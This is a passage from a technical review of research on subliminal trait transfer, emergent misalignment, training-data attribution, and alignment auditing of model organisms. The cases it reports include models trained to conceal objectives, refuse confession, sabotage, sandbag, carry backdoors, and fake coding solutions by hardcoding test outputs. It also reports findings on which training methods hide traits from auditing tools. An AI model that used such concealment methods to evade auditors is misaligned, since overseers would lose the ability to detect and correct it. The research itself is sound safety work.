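The student still has the weights $\theta_0$, so its scores differ from the teacher's by $J\Delta_T$. If it minimises half the squared difference, its gradient is $-J^\top J\Delta_T$. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so with learning rate $\eta$ the student's change is

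$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta_T.$$

The inner product of the two changes is then

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the two changes can't point in opposite directions. Their dot product is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs that the student imitates. Averaging over many inputs doesn't change this. If the teacher's step was $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\nabla L_T$, where $L_T$ is the loss on its own objective, the student's step changes that loss by about $-\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S/\varepsilon$, which is zero or negative.

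A toy model has two weights. Its score for "owl" is $w_1$, and its output on number lists is $w_1 + w_2$. The teacher's training raises $w_1$ by 2, so its number output also rises by 2. The student trains only on the numbers. Both weights affect them equally, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the student's training raises each weight by 0.2. Its owl score therefore rises by 0.2, though its training data contains nothing about owls.

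If the student starts from a different model, most of the difference between its scores and the teacher's is unrelated to owls. The two models also use their weights differently, so the inner product could be positive or negative.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, and it covers only the teacher's own objective. For example, if the toy model scored "eagle" by $w_1 - 2w_2$, the teacher's training would raise that score by 2 and the student's would lower it by 0.2. The theorem also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full list of scores, whereas real students are usually trained only on the tokens that the teacher chose. In the owl experiment, the teacher was the original model with an extra instruction, so its weights hadn't changed.

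### The signal as a steering vector

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how an instruction can have the same effect as a change in the weights. They made a steering vector by comparing a model's activations under an instruction such as "You love cats" with those under a neutral one. Adding this vector to the model's activations largely reproduced the instruction's effect. Adding the same vector for every input is mathematically equivalent to changing a bias, a weight that a layer adds regardless of its input. A teacher given such an instruction therefore behaves roughly as if its weights had changed, so the reasoning behind the theorem applies again.

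To test this, the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, and the students learned almost nothing about the trait. When they replaced the instruction with the vector, the students did learn the trait. Training had also shifted the students' activations in a direction close to the teacher's vector. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the new behaviour.

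This explains why some traits don't transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. When adding an animal's vector to the original Qwen model could make it name that animal, the preference usually passed to students. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students didn't learn those preferences.

It also explains the need for a shared model. A vector that means "cat" has side effects on the numbers a model writes, which depend on how that model arranges its features. Steering Qwen with its own vector made it better at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote under the same instruction, but steering the open model OLMo with its own version of the vector made it worse at predicting those numbers.

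The matrix $J^\top J$ distorts what the student learns. For example, the toy student changed $w_2$ as much as $w_1$. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a vector from noisy, distorted evidence. Correcting for the distortion brought the student's direction much closer to the teacher's. Without this correction, demonstrations of subliminal learning have usually needed tens of thousands of examples.

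### How fragile is the effect?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student is trained and tested. After LoRA fine-tuning, a Qwen student of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 1.0 per cent of its answers at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

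The opening instruction mattered just as much. One student was trained with an instruction telling it that it was ChatGPT. At rank 8, it mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 13.0 per cent when tested with none. An audit without the instruction could easily miss a trait this strong.

Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only when they combined low-rank training with an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients obscured the signal. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows the student's movement towards the teacher to be negligible.

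Calling the effect an artifact may sound too reassuring, because low-rank training and adaptive optimisers are both standard practice. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that an animal preference passed to student models through all eight new tasks the researchers tried. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) looked at 30 traits and found clusters of related traits in which training on one trait's data also affected others, though the effect on the original trait varied widely.

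Distillation between unrelated models probably carries less risk of transferring hidden traits. DeepSeek built R1 on its own base model and distilled it into Qwen and Llama models, so R1's hidden traits should have had little chance of passing to them. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a new version of a model on text from another version that shares the same base.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

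Even someone who has read and understood every example in a dataset may not predict how it will affect a model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. When asked about unrelated things, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did.

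In a control experiment, the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, which a scan of the code alone would not reveal.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment by comparing SAE features before and after fine-tuning. They found several features for misaligned personas, or characters that a model can play. One "toxic persona" feature controlled emergent misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. Reinforcement learning could also produce emergent misalignment, as could fine-tuning a model that had never had safety training. Fine-tuning on a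 few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

The persona seems to exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a few directions in the original model that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data have in common. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing them from the weight updates instead cut it only to 26.6 per cent. Adding the directions to a model with no harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

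*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds directions for character traits within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo-3's pretraining, and these early directions could still steer the finished chat model. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a base model already has.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of persona features in four open models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these human-written stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers they generated from the same content did. This may be because the stories describe villains, while the answers make the assistant speak as one. A filter that looks only for villainous subject matter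 would therefore flag a lot of fairly harmless text.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. If so, a single bad persona does not fully explain emergent misalignment, and suppressing one feature would leave part of the problem in place.

How far a persona spreads beyond the training prompts is at least somewhat predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a persona on prompts like those in training and on unfamiliar ones. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates often fall on a straight line. For an unsafe persona, the line was steeper when the researchers fine-tuned only a block of early layers than when they fine-tuned a block of later ones. The depth of the trained layers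 therefore affects how widely a model applies what it learns from narrow training.

### Tracing an answer back to its training data

Pretraining datasets are so large that people need a way to find the few documents that matter for a particular answer. The direct test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but this is rarely practical because retraining takes so much compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours just to check its attributions by retraining.

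Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Suppose the weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss $L$ over $N$ training examples, and let $q$ be the quantity of interest, such as the log probability of an answer. The influence of a training example $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

On the right, $\nabla L$ points opposite to the direction in which the example pushes the weights, and $\nabla q$ points in the direction that would raise $q$. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse amplifies flat directions, where a small push moves the weights a long way. Leaving out $z$ should change $q$ by about $-I(z)/N$.

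A model with one weight provides a simple check of the influence formula. It learns the average of 2, 4 and 9 by minimising half the squared error, so the weight settles at 5, and the Hessian is 1. The example 9 has a gradient of 5 − 9 = −4, so its influence on the weight is 4. Dividing this by the number of examples gives a predicted fall of 4/3 if the 9 is removed. The weight actually falls by 2, to 3, which is the average of 2 and 4. The estimate is poor because it assumes a small change, and removing one of three examples is a large change. With 1,000 examples, the error would be only 0.1 per cent.

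Influence functions are much harder to compute for language models, because a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store or invert. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters using a series of approximations. They replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that is easier to invert, and ignored interactions between different weight matrices. They then treated the block for each weight matrix as a product of two much smaller tables, one describing the matrix's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this reduces 281 trillion entries to about 34 million.

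The method still needs a gradient for every document it ranks. Ranking a whole pretraining dataset would take about as much computation as training on it once, so researchers usually search for a smaller set of likely documents and rank only those. They can miss the most important document if the search leaves it out.

Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential training passages often shared particular words with the answer in smaller models, but were more often related to it in theme in larger ones. A simple word search is therefore less likely to find the source of a stronger model's behaviour.

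How far to trust the rankings is still unclear. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that influence functions can be poor predictors of the effect of retraining a neural network without an example. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is smoothly curved around it, and neither assumption quite holds for large networks. The formula better approximates a small adjustment to the finished model that keeps its weights and predictions close to where they were.

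Attribution can also select documents for the wrong property. When a model answers a question about French tax law, training documents could rank highly because they concern tax or because they are in French. *Under the Influence* (2026) calls itself the first systematic evaluation of influence functions for language-model pretraining. To separate overlapping properties, it divides the training text into documents with and without a chosen property, then checks whether influence functions retrieve the right ones.

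*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever family supports their claim. For now, attribution is more useful for suggesting which documents to investigate than for proving which caused an answer. Some developers instead design models with attribution built in.

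Ranking documents by influence is also poorly suited to studying subliminal learning. Each list of numbers moves the student only slightly toward the teacher, and the trait comes from the combined effect of thousands of lists, so removing the ten most influential would probably change very little.

### Screening a dataset before training

A developer can also use a model's activations to estimate what a dataset will teach before training on it. Runjin Chen and colleagues described one such test in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as malice or flattery. For each training prompt $x$, they compared the activations $a$ on the training answer $y$ with those on the answer $y'$ that the model would have written itself. They then averaged the difference along the trait's direction $v$, scaled to length one:

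$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]\cdot v.$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of examples in the dataset. If the training answers average 3.1 along the direction for flattery and the model's own answers average 2.4, the difference is 0.7, and training will probably make the model more flattering. The comparison is needed because the model would answer some prompts with flattery even without this training. Chen and colleagues found that this difference predicted how much each trait changed after fine-tuning.

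The first training step may also provide an early warning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that even this step was linked to broad misalignment, and more strongly when the training examples implied worse intentions. A developer could take a few trial steps and measure movement along known persona directions before starting the full run. This check would miss any trait without a known direction.

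Blank and colleagues' comparison of prediction losses suggests another test for data that looks meaningless. If adding its "cat" vector helps a model predict a list of random-looking numbers, a cat-loving copy of that model may have written them. The researchers used the comparison to study why traits don't pass between models. A screening tool based on this comparison would have to try many possible traits on the same model that the developer intends to train.

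*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents STIFLE, a method for finding hidden traits without knowing in advance what to look for. STIFLE identified subliminal traits and stopped student models from learning them without harming their performance on the task. The results on the paper's eight new tasks concern animal preferences, which are easier to check than, for example, a tendency to sabotage certain kinds of code.

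Interpretability may help trace a model's behavior to its training data, as well as screen that data. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses it to make tracing more accurate and less compute-intensive. All these methods need the dataset and access to the model's activations, so for most leading models only the developer can use them.

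## Can interpretability tools find what fine-tuning put into a model?

An auditor who can't inspect a model's training data has to look for the data's effects in the finished model. To test whether this works, researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden trait and ask investigators to name it. The researchers chose the trait, so they can check every answer. They call the fine-tuned model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study.

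### From human teams to AI auditors

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to please reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the objective. Their methods included examining SAE features and prompting the model to write the user's next message.

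People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents attempted the same task many times. They could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to success, but outsiders usually have neither for a leading model. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on other models.

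Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour with either sample conversations showing it or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by imitation or by a stricter method that also penalised confessions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was right.

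With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals. It had a helper model write many openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This worked best on models trained on documents, probably because it led them to write similar documents.

Internal tools helped mainly with the easier targets. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty did particular harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

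A tool can also supply the right evidence to an agent that fails to use it. One model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into its programs. SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. In another case, features about AI governance helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. The scores therefore depend on the agent as well as the tools. These tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger agent might get more out of the tools.

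Fine-tuned behavior seems much harder to detect when it is concealed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an opposing team tried to mislead the auditors, who classified only one of five models correctly, and two once they could also train the models.

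### Traces on unrelated text

Auditors have an easier task if they also have the model from before fine-tuning. They can then look for differences, as crosscoders do with a shared dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a much simpler comparison often works. They ran both models on $N$ = 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer:

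$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\big].$$

Suppose fine-tuning on cake recipes changes the activations by (0.7, 0.3), (0.4, −0.2) and (0.4, −0.1) on three unrelated passages. The average change is (0.5, 0). Averaging cancels out the changes that depend on the passage and leaves what fine-tuning adds to the activations on every text.

The researchers read this average in two main ways. With a tool called Patchscope, they inserted it into a prompt about repeating words and recorded which words the model then produced. They also used it to steer the model while it answered ordinary requests. One of their models had learned a preference for cats through the subliminal learning described earlier, from lists of numbers in which the preference was invisible. Both methods easily revealed it from the activations. Patchscope's top words included "cat"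 and "kitty", and the steered model brought cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An AI agent that had these activation results and could send five prompts to both models identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation results did so for 39 per cent.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring cake-related text in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the corresponding part of the original model's. The loss rose on the fine-tuning documents in all three models they tested and fell on ordinary text in two.

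Mixing ordinary text into the training data should weaken the trace, because a constant lean towards cakes makes predictions about other subjects worse. As a toy example, suppose a lean of size $b$ gives a loss of $(b-1)^2$ on each cake document and $b^2$ on each ordinary one. The best lean is 1 with cake documents alone, 0.91 with one ordinary document for every ten about cakes, and 0.5 with equal numbers. A model that can tell the two kinds of text apart does better still by leaning only when the text is about cakes, which leaves no trace on unrelated text.

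In the experiments, adding just one ordinary document for every ten substantially weakened the trace, which suggests that the models did learn to tell the texts apart. With equal numbers, the agents could on average do no better than name the general subject. But dilution also weakened what the models learned. The trace disappeared fastest in Llama 3.2 1B, which also absorbed the planted false facts less well.

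### One trait, many ways to train it

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much the results of such tests depend on how researchers plant the trait. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Because a stronger trait is easier to detect, they adjusted the training so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. Few earlier comparisons had controlled for this.

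They used three kinds of fine-tuning, each with and without unrelated data: imitating sample conversations, training on invented documents, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes a model more likely to give a preferred answer than a rejected one. For a seventh, more realistic method, they repeated the DPO stage of the open model OLMo 2's original training, with some of the data altered to favour the trait.

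They then examined the models with steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For most traits and tools, some models were much easier to read than others, but no ranking of the training methods held throughout. The most consistent result was that models trained with the realistic method nearly always had the lowest or second-lowest scores with steering and the oracles.

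Szablewski and colleagues also retrained the submarine models on examples written by a language model instead of examples drawn from existing datasets. The retrained models showed the trait just as often, but it was generally harder to detect. Switching the base model from OLMo 2 to Gemma 3 sometimes changed which training methods made the trait easiest to detect. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the cake models, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the other differences.

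Distillation hid the traits better than most other methods. The researchers trained student models on the original models' answers, always using a different base model to limit subliminal learning. Activation oracles identified the trait with an average accuracy of 41.1 per cent in the original models, 16.3 per cent in the students, and 5.6 per cent in students of DPO-trained teachers. One possible reason is that the original training data had an unnatural style, which left its own traces in the models. The students saw the trait only within their teachers' ordinary answers.

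### Does dilution hide a trait?

The two groups got different results when they mixed in unrelated data. Minder and colleagues found that even a little reliably weakened the trace. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of both kinds of data. In their eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four.

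Part of the disagreement probably comes from the strength of the trait. Dilution weakens the trait unless researchers compensate with more or stronger training, as Szablewski and colleagues did. The loss of false beliefs in Llama 3.2 1B suggests that some of the earlier effect came from weaker learning, though the other two models kept more of what they had learned. The tools also differ. The logit lens is closer than an activation oracle to Minder and colleagues' method, and its usable results moderately favoured the earlier finding. Dilution may therefore remove a constant bias towards the training topic while leaving other evidence that an oracle can use.

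To make test models more realistic, Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the intended trait. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against mixing in chat data. In all six of their comparisons, the added data made the model's chain of thought easier to distinguish from the original model's, because the model picked up the data's style, such as bulleted lists. Their models had almost no readable trace without the chat data, so they did not need it.

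They prefer to move the finished weights part of the way back towards the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}.$$

One model showed the planted behaviour as often at $q$ = 0.8 as at $q$ = 1. As $q$ fell, the model also recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on other questions in the same field.

### Hidden rules and false explanations

An interpretability tool may seem useful only because the investigators never asked the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this with 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, each fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions using a hidden rule. In one scenario, the prompt listed ten facts about a car, and the model answered whether to buy it. A rule of depth 1, such as "buy any car with more than 200 horsepower", used one fact. A rule of depth 2 added a second fact, such as colour, and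 could set a different horsepower limit for each colour. The deepest rules used four facts.

A third of the models learned to explain their decisions honestly, a third learned to cite a false rule based on other facts, and a third learned no explanations. A language model acting as investigator received ten decisions and the output of one tool, and wrote its best guess at the rule. Another language model applied that guess to 90 new cases.

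Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new case $X$, $D$ the ten example decisions, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. The tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond what the other three already give. If an honest explanation settles the decision, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. If $I$ is 0.02, in units based on natural logarithms, the gain is at most ten percentage points.

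The table shows the average accuracy on new cases. Yes and no were roughly balanced, so guessing would score around 50 per cent.

| What the investigator had | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Examples and SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
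| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

When the model was honest, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only the gradient method and a related one, relevance patching, clearly improved on the examples alone. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy from 83.9 to 90.4 per cent on rules of depth 2, but only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent on rules of depth 4. It helped more when examples were scarce, adding about ten percentage points when the investigator had only three.

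Even these gains look modest, because a simple program with no access to the model's internals did almost as well. It searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three conditions, between 0.2 and 3.1 points below relevance patching. The program did have an advantage, because it was designed to search only for decision trees and the rule was one.

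The gradient method works better than most because it measures what would change the decision. If $\Delta$ is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and $e_t$ is the input vector for token $t$, the importance of fact $i$ is

$$g_i = \sum_{t \in i} \left\|\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t}\right\|.$$

If the rule ignores colour, a small change to the colour's input vectors should hardly affect $\Delta$. The logit lens can show that the model is processing the colour without showing whether the colour matters. In 80 of the car models, which fact was being scored explained 46.8 per cent of the variation in logit lens scores. Whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2.3 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for relevance patching.

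### Damaged test models

Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that perform poorly in such a simple setting are unlikely to work in real audits. This assumes that the test models are easier to interpret than real ones. Wang and colleagues found that the released Pando models had lost some of their ability to chat, and that their chains of thought had become easy to distinguish from the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models with DPO, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Across 19 of the Lottery models, the logit lens's success also correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Damage from fine-tuning may therefore explain some of the tools' failures.

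Wang and colleagues then built a more realistic set of tests, published in October 2026. They gave each version of Llama 3.1 8B one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treating young patients more aggressively, or giving Asian patients lower doses. An AI agent audited the 163 models that had properly learned their bias. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily.

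All three internal tools (SAE features, the Jacobian lens and honesty steering) helped with the racial bias. For the age bias, honesty steering lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Without internal tools, success depended largely on whether the models mentioned the bias in their chains of thought (correlation 0.79).

A bias wasn't always easier to find in a more realistic model. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in models with higher medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat ability. An auditor therefore can't simply correct a tool's score for the amount of damage to the test model.

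### From planted traits to natural ones

Tests with planted traits are most informative about deliberate tampering with a public model. Anyone can fine-tune an open model to add a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input includes a secret trigger, and upload the altered version. An auditor can then compare that version with the original, and the change is likely to be narrow and recent.

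*Diff Mining* (2026) lists the tokens that a fine-tuned model favours more than the original does. On a set of models with hidden biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) compares such methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, including some designed to evade particular methods. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" at the top of its list. A real auditor wouldn't know to look for that word, so a high rank is only part of a successful audit.

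Traits from ordinary training are harder to find. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad chat training, and the realistic DPO models in the Lottery were among the hardest to read. Tools in the Lottery generally did better when they could compare a model with an earlier version, but an auditor of a leading model may not have a suitable one.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected surprising answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function with parameters called "max" and "min". The names misled the model, which misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

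An AI agent then had to predict, from the original conversation, whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with activation oracles, SAEs or a tool that describes activations in free text. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The free-text tool's output included the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed behaviour.

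Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted traits are easier to find because they appear in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt. For example, if a model's activations represent cats while it processes a tax form, an auditor has an obvious clue. In the "max" and "min" case, the cause was already in the prompt, so the auditor had to work out which of many ordinary details mattered.

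This is a good reason not to assume that success with planted traits will carry over to natural ones, but the comparison isn't clean because the task also changed, from naming a hidden trait to predicting the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and activation patching, because these interventions could come too close to running the experiment that the agent was meant to predict. A lasting trait from ordinary training, such as a general tendency to flatter, might still show up on unrelated text. Szablewski and colleagues expect traits from earlier stages of training to be harder to detect, because those traits would be more entangled with everything else the model learned, but their experiments altered only the DPO stage.

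## Do interpretability methods keep up as models grow?

Most of the models in those audits had 70 billion parameters or fewer, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. An interpretability method keeps up if the resources it needs grow no faster than those the model needs, and if it still explains a useful share of what the model does. Researchers have studied these two conditions most closely for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

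### How large is a full set of SAEs?

An SAE consists mainly of an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix, each with one entry for every pairing of a feature with a number in the activation vector. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers. An SAE with 32 times as many features as there are numbers in the vector has 262,144 features, so each matrix has about 2.15 billion entries and each SAE about 4.3 billion. One SAE per layer makes about 344 billion parameters in total, nearly five times as many as the model has.

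If a model has $L$ layers of width $d$ and each layer's SAE has a dictionary $m$ times as wide, the SAEs have $2mLd^2$ parameters in total. A conventional transformer has about $12Ld^2$, ignoring its vocabulary. The SAEs are therefore about $m/6$ times as large as the model, whatever its size, and the compute they need would grow in proportion to the model's if the same $m$ always sufficed.

Results from 2024 suggest that it doesn't. Leo Gao and other researchers at OpenAI trained SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. For a fixed number of active features, the share of the variance that an SAE with $n$ features failed to explain followed

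$$\text{error}(n) = A\,n^{-b} + c.$$

With 32 features active at a time, $b$ is about 0.16 and $c$ about 0.2 in their fit. Making the dictionary ten times larger would reduce the first term by about 31 per cent, but about a fifth of the variance would stay unexplained at any dictionary size. Allowing more active features lowers $c$ but gives an analyst more to read at every token. The researchers also found that larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error. For these models, the error also fell more slowly as the SAEs grew. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from their largest SAE, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

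Anthropic's largest effort that year was a dictionary of 34 million features for one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65 per cent of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They estimated that a concept which appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary of around a billion working features. For a single layer of width 8,192, such a dictionary would have 16 trillion parameters. Finding rare concepts matters for safety because an auditor may be looking for something that the model rarely represents. The researchers expected finding all the features in all the layers to take much more compute than training the model had.

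Open suites have grown since then. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Training it took more than a fifth of the compute used for GPT-3, but only roughly a seventh of the compute used for the two Gemma models, so building a useful but incomplete set is practical. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. Its developers trained more than a trillion parameters in total and stored about 110 petabytes of data.

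Enthusiasm for SAEs faded mainly for reasons other than cost. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that SAEs still worked when researchers applied them to leading models. The team spent much of 2024 lowering the reconstruction error, but could not infer from a lower error what SAEs could do. It learned more from practical tests. It had expected classifiers built on SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs were most useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall any facts about a person. When researchers already knew what they wanted to study, building a dataset for the purpose worked better.

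The reconstruction objective may be part of the problem. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues point out that an SAE can learn the structure of the dataset instead of that of the network's computation. They train SAEs to preserve the network's final output, which favors features that affect the model's predictions.

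Anthropic has kept working on SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version from June that works on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. Other work has moved to tools with fewer parameters. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, needs only one $d \times d$ matrix per layer. For the 80-layer model, that is 5.4 billion parameters, one sixty-fourth as many as the set of SAEs. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting activations into clusters and discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. The improved lens still uses one matrix per layer, and it more reliably shows the intermediate results in a model's reasoning.

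### Tracing circuits in larger models

In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early test of circuit analysis at scale. They studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, but a small set of heads and MLPs produced most of this behaviour. Some heads seemed to recognise the correct answer by its position in the list, for instance as the second item. This explanation accounted for less of the behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

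Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott cite the study as a warning in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), because months of intensive work produced a partial explanation of one narrow skill. The study did show that existing techniques could run on a model of that size. The bottleneck was the time people needed to work out what the components meant.

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, automate much of this search. Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to reproduce the outputs of the network's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Then, for a single prompt, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values and add error terms to correct for the transcoder's errors.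 Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the earlier feature's strength times a fixed weight.

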